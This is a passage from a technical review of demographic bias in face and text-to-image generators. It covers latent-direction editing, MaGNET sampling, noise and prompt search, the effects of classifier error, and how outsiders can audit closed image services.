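To control several attributes at once, Tan and colleagues add up the moves in step 3. This works because the directions are nearly perpendicular. For the eight groups formed by age, gender and whether a face is Black, the imbalance fell from 0.726 to 0.016. At 0.016, a typical group makes up about 10% to 15% of the faces, compared with 12.5% at exact balance.

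Step 3 might push codes outside the typical region, but most of the imbalance disappeared even without that step. In one variant, Tan and colleagues fitted the mixtures to ordinary codes that already produced faces in each group. For the four groups formed by gender and whether a face is Black, the imbalance was 0.029, compared with 0.608 under ordinary sampling and 0.010 with the full method. They think the edits in step 3 helped by supplying more varied codes for the rare groups.

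When an attempt to rebalance a generator's output fails, the cause may be the method rather than the generator's capabilities. StyleFlow, an earlier method for controlling StyleGAN2's faces, left age and gender more uneven (0.181) than ordinary sampling did (0.121). Tan and colleagues' method reduced the unevenness to 0.020.

Later methods also leave the generator's weights unchanged. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) describes GANDiffFace, which moves latent codes along similar directions in StyleGAN3 to control race, age and gender in synthetic datasets. In *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes*, a separate trained module supplies the frozen generator with noise that makes it produce each group equally often.

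### Errors in the labels

Tan and colleagues used the same classifiers to find the directions, filter the codes and measure the final balance, so any classifier mistakes could easily go unnoticed. They assumed that the classifiers were "reasonably good". In the earlier example, a group has a true share of 4%, and a classifier recognises 84% of its members but wrongly adds 5% of everyone else. Selecting equal numbers of faces that this classifier labels as members and non-members would give a measured share of 50%, but a true share of only 21%.

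Tan and colleagues ran their generated faces through two commercial programs to test those programs for bias, and the results also provide an outside check on gender. The output of Microsoft's program matched the intended gender for 97.5% of the female faces and 99.3% of the male ones, and that of Face++ matched for 95.8% and 99.2%. The gender balance is therefore probably real. The evidence for the racial balance comes from a single classifier, trained on a different set of photographs.

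The directions may also be skewed towards stereotypical members of a group, because they come from the faces with the most extreme classifier scores. This is less of a worry for Black faces. The classifier labelled about 900 of the 50,000 faces as Black, so the top 2% (1,000 faces) must have included nearly all of them. But step 3 moves every code well past the boundary, which could exaggerate the features the classifier relies on.

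### Variety after editing

The edit also removes some variety directly. Ordinary old faces lie at many distances from the boundary between young and old, but after step 3 all the faces lie at the same distance. The Gaussian mixture may remove more variety, because each of its ten clusters has at most about 250 codes on average, too few to determine how 512 numbers vary together.

Tan and colleagues say that their method preserves quality and diversity, but they support this with sample images rather than measurements for each group. It is reasonable to doubt that the Black faces it produces are varied, because the network learned from so few. *SynthFaces* (2026), which presents a balanced dataset of synthetic people, warns that combinations of attributes that are rare in its generator's training data may come out less varied or less realistic. The REDs study, described earlier, also found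 less variety around dark-skinned faces.

It is unclear whether the edited codes were typical, because a distance of 3 in W does not correspond to a fixed number of standard deviations. Converting w into a nearly Gaussian vector, as Zhu and colleagues did, would make it possible to check.

### Balanced faces as a test of PULSE

Tan and colleagues also tested PULSE on their balanced faces, providing figures that the dispute on Twitter had lacked. They shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged them with PULSE, and checked whether the classifier gave the same label. The label changed for 76.4% of Black faces and 34.3% of Asian faces, but only 0.5% of white faces.

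StyleGAN2 generated all of these faces, so a network trained on the same photographs as PULSE's generator could produce the Black faces that PULSE altered. This makes it less likely that PULSE's generator was unable to produce them, but doesn't prove that it could. PULSE searches the original StyleGAN, which may have no latent code for a face that StyleGAN2 can produce. The faces also came from rebalanced codes, so they may be less typical than random samples.

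### Directions from human labels

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to test gender classifiers on faces that differed in only one respect, but StyleGAN2's samples skewed towards white faces. They generated 5,000 faces from random codes and had five people rate each for skin colour, age, gender, hair length and other attributes. To find directions in the latent space, they fitted linear models that predict these ratings from w. They used human ratings because a biased classifier would pass its bias on to the directions.

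To make a set of matched faces, the researchers moved a random code to the point where the models for skin colour, hair length and gender were all neutral. They then moved it in both directions along each attribute, producing eight faces that covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They corrected this by making each direction perpendicular to the boundary directions of the other attributes.

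People then rated all 8,000 faces from 1,000 such sets, because the edits did not always work as intended. In one example, raters saw a man where the researchers had intended a woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake or fell between two categories, which left 5,713.

These faces are better evidence of capability than Tan and colleagues' because people confirmed both the labels and the realism. The removals could also have tested whether StyleGAN2 draws dark-skinned faces as well as other faces. Half of the original faces were meant to have dark skin, so if the quality is equal, about half of the faces removed as fake should have been dark-skinned. The total of 2,287 removals does not show whether this happened, because it combines fake-looking faces with ambiguous ones.

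Some edits caused unwanted changes. Lengthening men's hair often added beards, and when the researchers made dark-skinned men look female, the faces tended to gain earrings. The experiment therefore shows that StyleGAN2 can generate dark-skinned women, but not whether it can generate them in as many different ways as light-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues noted that no tools yet existed to determine which faces and combinations of attributes a generator can produce.

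### Sampling the outputs evenly

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, changed the choice of codes without using any labels. Many generators are piecewise linear, which means that within each small region of the latent space the output is G(z) = Az + b, for some matrix A and vector b. In that region, the generator multiplies volume by

σ = √det(AᵀA).

For example, suppose a code has two numbers, an image has three, and the generator maps (z₁, z₂) to (3z₁, 2z₂, 0). Then AᵀA has 9 and 4 on its diagonal, its determinant is 36, and σ is 6. A square of codes becomes a rectangle with six times the area.

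Where σ is large, the generator spreads few codes over many different outputs, so ordinary sampling rarely produces any particular one. MaGNET compensates by drawing many codes evenly from a region of the latent space, computing σ for each, and choosing among them with probability proportional to σ. About 250,000 codes were enough for StyleGAN2. Humayun and colleagues estimate σ from only the directions in which the generator stretches space most, so the outputs are approximately even.

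Humayun and colleagues point out that sampling the outputs evenly gives groups equal shares only if they occupy equal volumes among the outputs. Suppose group B holds 10% of evenly drawn codes, with σ = 6 for B and σ = 1 for everyone else. The total weights are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 for B and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the rest, so B's share rises from 10% to 40%. Swapping the two values of σ would instead reduce B's share to 1.8%. A group's volume may depend on things unrelated to the group, such as how varied the backgrounds are.

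The result also depends on where the method measures volume. Applying it to StyleGAN2's final images made the faces vary more in physical features and accessories, while applying it to the intermediate vectors w made gender and age more evenly distributed. The split between female and male faces went from 67–33 to 60–40, which the paper describes as a 41.2% reduction in gender bias because the gap fell from 34 percentage points to 20.

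Since the weights stayed the same, at least part of the original gap came from the choice of codes. But the size of that gap is uncertain. Both studies used networks trained on FFHQ, yet Tan and colleagues' figure for ordinary StyleGAN2 samples implies a split of about 53–47. Different classifiers could explain the discrepancy, as could truncation, which Humayun and colleagues used in many of their face experiments.

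MaGNET can also reveal the limits of a generator. Humayun and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten eights, most of them coloured cyan. MaGNET made the output colours much more even, but reds remained too rare. The researchers explain that the training data contained few red digits, so the network had not learned that part of the range correctly and no choice of codes could recover it.

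When applied to a Progressive GAN that generates faces, MaGNET produced more people under 30, more bald people and more hats, but also more images that did not look like celebrity faces at all. This side effect is predictable because MaGNET gives extra weight to latent codes at the borders between clusters, where the generator stretches space most.

MaGNET assumes that the generator has learned its subject well. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists testing this assumption as an open problem. Humayun and colleagues suggest training several generators on different subsets of the same data and checking whether MaGNET samples the same range of images from each.

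### Newer diffusion models

Researchers have since rebalanced unconditional diffusion models, which take no prompt. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) tried to make a model trained on FFHQ produce equal shares of four racial categories without changing its weights. Under ordinary sampling, 56% of the faces would have had to change category to make the shares equal. One category must therefore have made up 81% of the faces, presumably the one that combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. Their method reduced the 56% to 2.8%, and reduced the equivalent figure for 24 combinations of age, gender and race from 57% to 11%.

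Image quality did not seem to suffer. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, improved from 50.7 to 45.6. But the real images had the target mix of groups, so better balance would lower the FID even if no individual face improved.

A cruder form of guidance on the same model still left 37% of faces in the wrong category and raised the FID to 104. Someone who tried only that method might have concluded that the model could not make good faces of the rarer groups.

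Luan and colleagues adjusted the unfinished image at every step of sampling, rather than only choosing different starting noise, and penalised large adjustments. Big enough adjustments could force almost any image, so their success is weaker evidence of capability than success with rejection sampling would be. They also used the same kind of classifier to steer the faces and to count them.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, likewise steered a frozen model at every step. The model had learned from celebrity photographs, and pairs of sentences, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses", described the groups. The table gives the distance from equal shares, followed by the FID against a balanced set of real photographs.

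| Sampling | Gender | Race | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.666 / 73.9 |
| Weaker steering | 0.057 / 50.7 | 0.159 / 54.2 | 0.183 / 45.4 |
| Stronger steering | 0.008 / 50.7 | 0.008 / 58.2 | 0.065 / 59.8 |

The distances for gender and glasses include a correction for classifier error. If the distance is defined in the usual way, about 3% of the ordinary faces wore glasses, compared with about 37% under weaker steering and 45% under stronger steering.

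Stronger steering brought the faces closer to the mix in the reference photographs, which by itself should have lowered the FID. But the FID stayed the same for gender and rose by 4 points for race and 14 for glasses. For race and glasses, therefore, the stronger steering improved balance but reduced quality or variety. In the paper's examples, steering towards equal numbers of men and women turned every face to the front. Adding a term that rewards unusual images restored some variety in pose, but barely changed the FID under stronger steering.

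The model may be poor at drawing glasses on most faces, or strong steering may spoil faces it could otherwise draw well. Unsteered samples could help distinguish these explanations. About 300 of every 10,000 would show glasses. If people judged those faces to be as good and as varied as an equal number without glasses, the steering would be the more likely cause.

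## Text-to-image models: searching the noise and the prompt

StyleGAN computes a face from a latent code alone, but a text-to-image model has two inputs, the starting noise z and a prompt s. A text encoder converts the prompt into a vector of numbers e(s), called its embedding, and the image network then computes G(z, e(s)). For a fixed prompt, the share of group B depends only on the noise. If people type prompt s with frequency q(s), the group's overall share is

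Σ q(s) · P(G(z, e(s)) ∈ B).

B can therefore be rare because few noise samples produce it whatever the prompt, or because few do so under the prompts people usually type. Suppose 5% of noise samples produce a woman for the prompt "engineer" and 99% do for "woman engineer". If the images are good, the model can draw women engineers from ordinary noise, and the 5% comes from how it responds to the shorter prompt.

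A gradient search can adjust either the noise or the embedding. Words are harder to search because there is no small step from one word to the next.

### Noise chosen for variety

Four random noises often give four very similar pictures for the same prompt. To measure this, Harrington and colleagues used the Vendi score. A separate network converts each picture into a feature vector, and the similarity of every pair goes into a 4 by 4 table. If p₁ to p₄ are the eigenvalues of that table, divided by their sum, the score is

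exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Harrington and colleagues froze the model and the prompt and adjusted four noises together to make the pictures differ. The diversity score is 1 if the pictures are identical and 4 if their feature vectors are all at right angles.

| Model | Vendi score, random noise | Vendi score, after search | Quality, random noise | Quality, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.284 | 0.292 |
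| Flux.1 schnell | 2.01 | 2.75 | 0.304 | 0.293 |

Both networks can therefore produce more varied pictures than they usually do. The perfect score for SDXL-Turbo probably overstates the gain, because the search maximised a closely related measure based on the same features. A measure of variety that the search did not use rose from 0.262 to 0.457, so much of the gain is real. The search also optimised the quality score for SDXL-Turbo. In another test, where Flux generated pictures from prompts averaging 67 words, a quality score that the search had not used fell only from 0.217 to 0.215.

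These scores measure visual variety, not demographic balance. Four pictures of men in different clothes, poses and artistic styles could score close to 4, while a gender-balanced set of two identical pictures of a man and two identical pictures of a woman could score at most 2. Learning whether the search changes the share of women would require counting the women before and after.

Some of these searches scored quality with CLIP, a pair of networks that measures how well an image matches a text. Kuchlous and colleagues found that CLIP scored images of male medical professionals 0.02 higher than images of female ones for "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A search that maximises this score could therefore favour male doctors and female nurses. To correct this, they compared each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and kept the higher score, which stayed roughly constant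 whatever the gender ratio.

The values in the optimised noise still followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but neighbouring values were no longer independent, because the search had mostly changed the broad patches. A test of the bell curve alone would miss this. When Harrington and colleagues drew random noise with slightly stronger broad patches and ran no search, the Vendi score rose to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.21 for Flux, so some of the sameness comes from the prior.

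### Noise chosen for rare objects

Text-to-image models draw some objects incorrectly even when the prompt names them. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of each of 1,000 kinds of object. A classifier recognised nearly all the common kinds but only about half of the pictures of the rarest quarter, such as pay phones and oxygen masks. Many of the rare kinds had appeared thousands of times in the training data, so the researchers doubted that the model had failed to learn them. They proposed that training on a common object covers most of the noise space, while training on a rare one covers only small areas, so the model draws the rare object correctly only when it starts from noise in those areas.

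Their method, SeedSelect, looks for such noise with the help of a few reference photographs. It minimises

λ·L_semantic + (1 − λ)·L_appearance,

with λ = 0.9. The first loss is the distance between the new picture's CLIP features and the average features of the references. The second compares the compressed versions of the pictures value by value. The search sends gradients back through every denoising step and changes only the starting noise, which takes one to four minutes per picture.

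The table shows how often classifiers recognised the rare classes, those with fewer than 10,000 mentions in the training captions.

| Test set | Random noise | Fine-tuned model | SeedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday objects and animals | 52.2% | 61.4% | 76.1% |
| CUB, birds | 52.0% | 60.9% | 80.9% |
| iNaturalist, plant and animal species | 26.9% | 34.1% | 68.8% |

Searching the noise worked better than fine-tuning the network on reference photographs. The search did not use the classifiers, and human raters also preferred SeedSelect's pictures to the fine-tuned model's. On ImageNet, a standard measure of image quality barely changed, and variety fell only slightly.

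These averages don't show whether the search recovered any class that random noise never produces, but success rates for individual species would. If every iNaturalist species had a success rate of 26.9%, ten random pictures would include at least one correct one 96% of the time, and picking the best would be enough. If the success rate were instead near 100% for a quarter of the species and near zero for the rest, SeedSelect must have found pictures that random sampling rarely or never gives.

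The reference photographs might also have supplied the missing knowledge. A search over thousands of numbers can produce images of things a network never learned, as with the cats from StyleGAN's face model, and neither loss measures whether the noise is typical. But Samuel and colleagues report poor pictures of concepts with only a few training examples, which counts against this explanation. If the search simply copied the references into the noise, it should work about as well for those concepts as for any other. Running the same search on a model trained without the object would help test this explanation.

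A noise that works for one prompt also doesn't generally work for another, so no part of the noise space corresponds to pay phones across prompts. Other methods keep the same noise and change the prompt while the picture is forming. *ADAPT* describes one called R2F, which uses a language model to find a more common concept related to the rare one and adds it as another prompt. The language model's answers vary, which makes the pictures vary too.

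### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

A model may have learned to draw something before ordinary prompts can bring it out. In their experiments with coloured circles, Park and colleagues could get small blue circles earlier in training by strengthening the signal for blue than by using ordinary prompts. They then took the part of the final model that processes the prompt and inserted it into versions from earlier in training. Those versions began to draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts at about the stage when strengthening the signal had begun to work. The rest of the network could therefore draw the circles by then, and later training mainly connected the prompt to that ability.

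Incomplete descriptions can delay or prevent this connection. In another experiment, the models learned from red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and had to draw blue triangles. The researchers removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles, so "triangle" alone often described a red shape. As they removed it more often, the models drew purple triangles and finally red ones when asked for blue. With the word missing from half the descriptions, ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. With an exaggerated colour value, the models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

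Captions of people may have a similar effect. Suppose a dataset has photographs of 70 male and 30 female engineers, with all the men captioned "engineer" but half of the women captioned "woman engineer". Men then appear in 82% of the photographs captioned simply "engineer", although they are only 70% of the engineers. A model could learn to draw women engineers well and still show too few when the prompt doesn't mention gender. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used simple shapes in 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

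### Prompts with similar embeddings

Kuchlous and colleagues proved that a skew can follow from the embedding alone. Let b be the prompt "nurse" and a + b the prompt "woman nurse". Assume that changing the embedding by some distance changes the network's estimate at each denoising step by at most L times that distance. If

‖e(b) − e(a + b)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T),

where T is the length of the denoising process, then the total variation distance between the images for the two prompts is at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.05 and "woman nurse" always gives a woman, then "nurse" gives a woman at least 95% of the time.

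The proof adds up the differences between the two sets of estimates over the whole process. By a standard theorem on random processes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two image distributions is at most

T · L² · ‖e(b) − e(a + b)‖² ≤ ε².

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, so it is below ε. If the images for "man nurse" hardly overlap with those for "woman nurse", they must also differ greatly from those for "nurse".

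The condition is very hard to meet, as Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose embeddings have length 1, L is 10, T is 9 and ε is 0.05. The two embeddings must then lie within 0.0017 of each other, an angle of about a tenth of a degree. Guidance makes the condition stricter, because a guidance scale of 4 can multiply the effect of the embedding by five. A biased embedding more usually means one where "nurse" is somewhat closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse", and the theorem gives no useful limit in that case.

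Evidence about ordinary embeddings has to come from experiments. Across 146 professions, Kuchlous and colleagues found a mild correlation between the gender lean of CLIP's text embeddings and the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. But the training photographs may have caused both, and CLIP was also used to label the generated images.

They therefore trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic portraits of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, half men and half women in each category. The only bias was in the embeddings, which were learned from news text and placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The trained model drew women in 59.6% of its pictures of nurses, 50.4% of its pictures of people with no stated occupation and 44.6% of its pictures of philosophers.

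Each word had its own embedding and was paired with equal numbers of men and women in training, so a perfectly trained model would have drawn equal numbers in each category, whatever the embeddings were. If the effect is real, it probably arose because the network had not fully learned to distinguish the embeddings.

The samples were small. Two reviewers labelled 109 pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers, and chance would produce a 15-point difference between the two professions about one time in fifty. The reviewers had already discarded 61 of the 170 pictures of nurses, for reasons such as poor quality or unclear gender. If 40 of those had been meant to show men and 21 to show women, the original split would have been almost even. The experiment suggests that biased embeddings can skew a model trained on balanced data, but it should be repeated with more pictures and several training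 runs.

### Prompts chosen to bring out a skew

Changing a few words can have a much larger effect. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, found that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Their method looks for prompts that don't mention gender or race but still produce mostly one group. It maximises

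log P(s) + λ·log P(A | s),

where P(s) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt, and P(A | s) is the estimated probability that the picture shows group A, averaged over several noises. The language model proposes one word or part of a word at a time, and the method keeps the highest-scoring beginnings. To estimate P(A | s), simple classifiers read the image network's internal values.

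The term log P(s) keeps the prompt close to what people might type, and so plays the same role as the Gaussian prior in a noise search. A gradient method without this term produced prompts such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and more than 90% of its prompts named a gender.

The researchers also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that others had debiased by fine-tuning its text encoder. The table gives the share of men, as judged by a separate image classifier.

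| Source of the prompts | Original model | Debiased model | Prompts naming a gender (debiased model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 53% | 49% | 0% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 1% |
| Language model asked for biased prompts | 67% | 66% | 0% |
| Search with λ = 10 | 76% | 66% | 0% |
| Search with λ = 100 | 92% | 79% | 22% |

The debiased model looked balanced on the handwritten prompts, which all had the form "A photo of the face of a doctor, a person". On more descriptive prompts, it still drew too many men. The 79% is partly due to prompts that named a gender, but even if all of those prompts produced only men, the remaining prompts would have averaged 73% men. At the lower setting, the search found no more skew than a language model that was asked for biased prompts.

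The remaining skew mostly favoured men. When Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce women, the debiased model drew women only 43% to 51% of the time, depending on the language model that wrote the prompts. The fine-tuning had probably corrected the output for prompts like the handwritten ones without removing the associations that other descriptions trigger.

These searches also show that the model could draw many more women engineers than it usually did. Women appeared in 21% of the original model's pictures for language-model prompts about engineers, but in 68% for prompts chosen by the search, with the same weights and noise distribution. However, some of the prompts implied a gender without naming one. One described an engineer "serving cake at a celebration" in a red dress and a pearl, so a high share of women in response to it does not reveal a hidden bias in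 how the model depicts engineers.

It is also unclear where in the model the phrase "with intense focus" has its effect, because two explanations would give the same count. The text encoder might place the phrase close to descriptions of men, or the image network might have learned from photographs that people who look focused are usually men.

### Learned directions in the noise

A skew that appears under an ordinary prompt can sometimes be reduced without touching the prompt. In López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues' *Latent Directions*, the researchers generate images, save their latents and use these to learn a direction d. They then add the direction to the starting noise with a chosen weight α:

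z′ = z + α·d.

The prompt and its embedding stay the same while the diffusion model's noise vector changes, much as Tan and colleagues shifted the latent vector in StyleGAN2.

A small shift can balance a fairly rare group. Suppose a picture shows group B whenever the noise lies more than 1.75 standard deviations out along d, which happens 4% of the time. Shifting every noise sample by 1.75 along d raises the share to 50%, and ordinary sampling could still easily produce the shifted samples. If B needs noise 6 standard deviations out, a shift of 6 gives the same balance, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce the shifted samples, even though their length would look normal. The size of the shift is therefore better evidence of the group's original share than the method's success is.

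Adding the direction d might also introduce information that the noise did not contain. If the training images came from prompts that named a group, d could contain a faint pattern typical of pictures of that group, and adding it would work partly like a second prompt. One could test this by checking whether random noises that already lie far along d produce the group more often than other noises do. If they do, the direction was already part of how the model's noise space is organised.

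Directions can also exist inside the image network. *SCALEX* uses ordinary text prompts to find them in an internal layer called H-space, without retraining. It detects gender bias in prompts about professions by examining the associations between these directions. This comes closer to measuring the model's representation than counting its pictures does, but the internal values depend on both the noise and the prompt.

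Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested eight text-to-image models and three debiasing methods with 47,040 prompts. They found that interventions on one protected attribute often had unintended effects on unrelated ones. A method that balances gender should therefore also be checked for changes in age and race.

### Whether biased pictures show a biased latent space

*T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about where the bias lies, concluding that five open models encode stereotypes in their latent spaces. Each model generated 100 images for each of ten prompts, such as "A photo of a doctor". Nine people of different backgrounds labelled the apparent race and gender of every person shown, and the study used the majority label.

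The skews were large. FLUX.1-dev drew only white CEOs, 3% of them women. Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures had the widest racial mix but still mostly showed white people. Nearly all the caregivers and nurses in the study's images were women.

But Sufian and colleagues never measured a latent space. They did not move the noise, compare embeddings or examine internal values. Their counts estimate P(G(z, e(s)) ∈ B) for ten prompts, and each count combines the effects of the noise, the text encoder, the image network and the sampler's settings. They attribute the skews largely to unbalanced training data, but they did not count the people in that data. If "latent space" means everything a model has learned, the claim is true, but we cannot tell from it what to change.

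Some of their results show that the prompt has a strong effect. Qwen-Image drew East Asian people in 95% to 99% of its pictures for most professions, but 98% of its politicians were white. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly white people except when asked for caregivers, 75% of whom were Black. The noise came from the same distribution for every profession, so it can't explain these reversals alone. Qwen-Image can draw white people and Kandinsky can draw Black people, at least in one role, so a general inability to draw those groups can't explain why they are rare in other roles.

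Separating the possible causes would take experiments that change one thing at a time:

- To test the text encoder, replace the embedding of "CEO" with one adjusted to be equally close to "male CEO" and "female CEO", and leave the image network alone.
- To test the noise, keep the prompt fixed and check whether men and women come from separate regions of the noise space.
- To test the training data, train two copies of a model on different mixes of people, with the same text encoder and captions of the same form.

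These causes can interact. Adjusting the embedding might balance the pictures even if the skew began with the training captions. Correcting the skew in the embedding therefore does not necessarily show that it originated there.

### Models that expose no gradients

Most commercial image services do not give outsiders the model's weights or internal values, but outsiders can still measure how often a group appears in the pictures. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including proprietary ones. On average, 25.9% of the proprietary models' photographs were biased, compared with 35.5% of their storyboards and 44.1% of their comics. An audit that used only photographs would have missed much of this bias.

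The increase may arise because a comic has several panels, and so more chances to include a stereotype, even if the models are no more biased when they draw comics. If each panel independently had a 25.9% chance of being biased, 45% of two-panel comics would contain at least one biased panel. A fair comparison would also score single panels.

An auditor can test capability by naming the group in the prompt. A model that draws no women for "a CEO" may still draw women CEOs well when asked. Raters who don't know the prompts can compare pictures for "a woman CEO" and "a man CEO". If the two sets are equally good and varied, the model can draw both, and the problem is how it responds when the prompt leaves gender open. If the pictures of women are worse, the model may be unable to draw them well or may respond badly to that wording, so the auditor should try other wordings.

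The method of Plitsis and colleagues needs the model's internal values, so it does not run directly on a closed service. An auditor could instead try prompts found on an open model, or search without gradients by judging each candidate prompt by its finished pictures. A single search that compared 25 candidates at each of 20 steps, with four pictures per candidate, would require 2,000 pictures.

Some services let users fix the random seed, the number from which the program generates its noise. An auditor can then compare two prompts on the same noise, but cannot follow a gradient from seed to seed, because consecutive seeds such as 41 and 42 give unrelated noises. To search the noise, the auditor can only try many seeds and keep the best pictures.

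A commercial service may also change the prompt before the image generator receives it. Kuchlous and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini tried to add diversity to pictures where it was historically inaccurate. Balanced outputs from such a service could come from a balanced generator or from added words such as "woman" or "Black". An outside audit therefore measures the whole service. Only someone with access to the generator could give it the original prompt and check whether the outputs were still skewed.
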